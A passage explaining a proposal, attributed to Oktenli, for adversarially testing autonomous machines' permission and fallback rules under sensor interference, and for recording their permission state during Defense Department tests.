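Ordinary reliability tests provide little evidence about deliberate interference. Three hundred successful fallbacks are good evidence against a random fault, but an attacker looks for conditions that engineers did not try. Oktenli therefore wants a team of testers to attack both the sensors and the rules for restoring permission. He points out that US Department of Defense test procedures already call for electronic attack and adversarial inputs, but do not explicitly require testers to record which permissions the system holds at each moment.

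That record would answer several of his questions. It would show whether permission ended when it was designed to, whether it came back too early, whether bursts of interference repeatedly switched it on and off, and whether old evidence could restore it after the software had changed.

For machines on leases, testers with legal approval could test each of the four responses against the four threats on a closed range or in a shielded building. They should apply the same interference to versions that resume at once, wait or latch. For each run, they would record how far the machine travelled without permission, how often it changed state and how far it finished from its intended end state. They should also record how long the interference had to last to keep the machine out of service, to show when a longer wait began to help the attacker more than the operator.

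A fleet test should disable one issuer, then two, and count how many machines begin their fallbacks each minute. Testers could start in simulation, but they would also need some real machines to find out whether supposedly independent issuers, receivers and position checks fail together.
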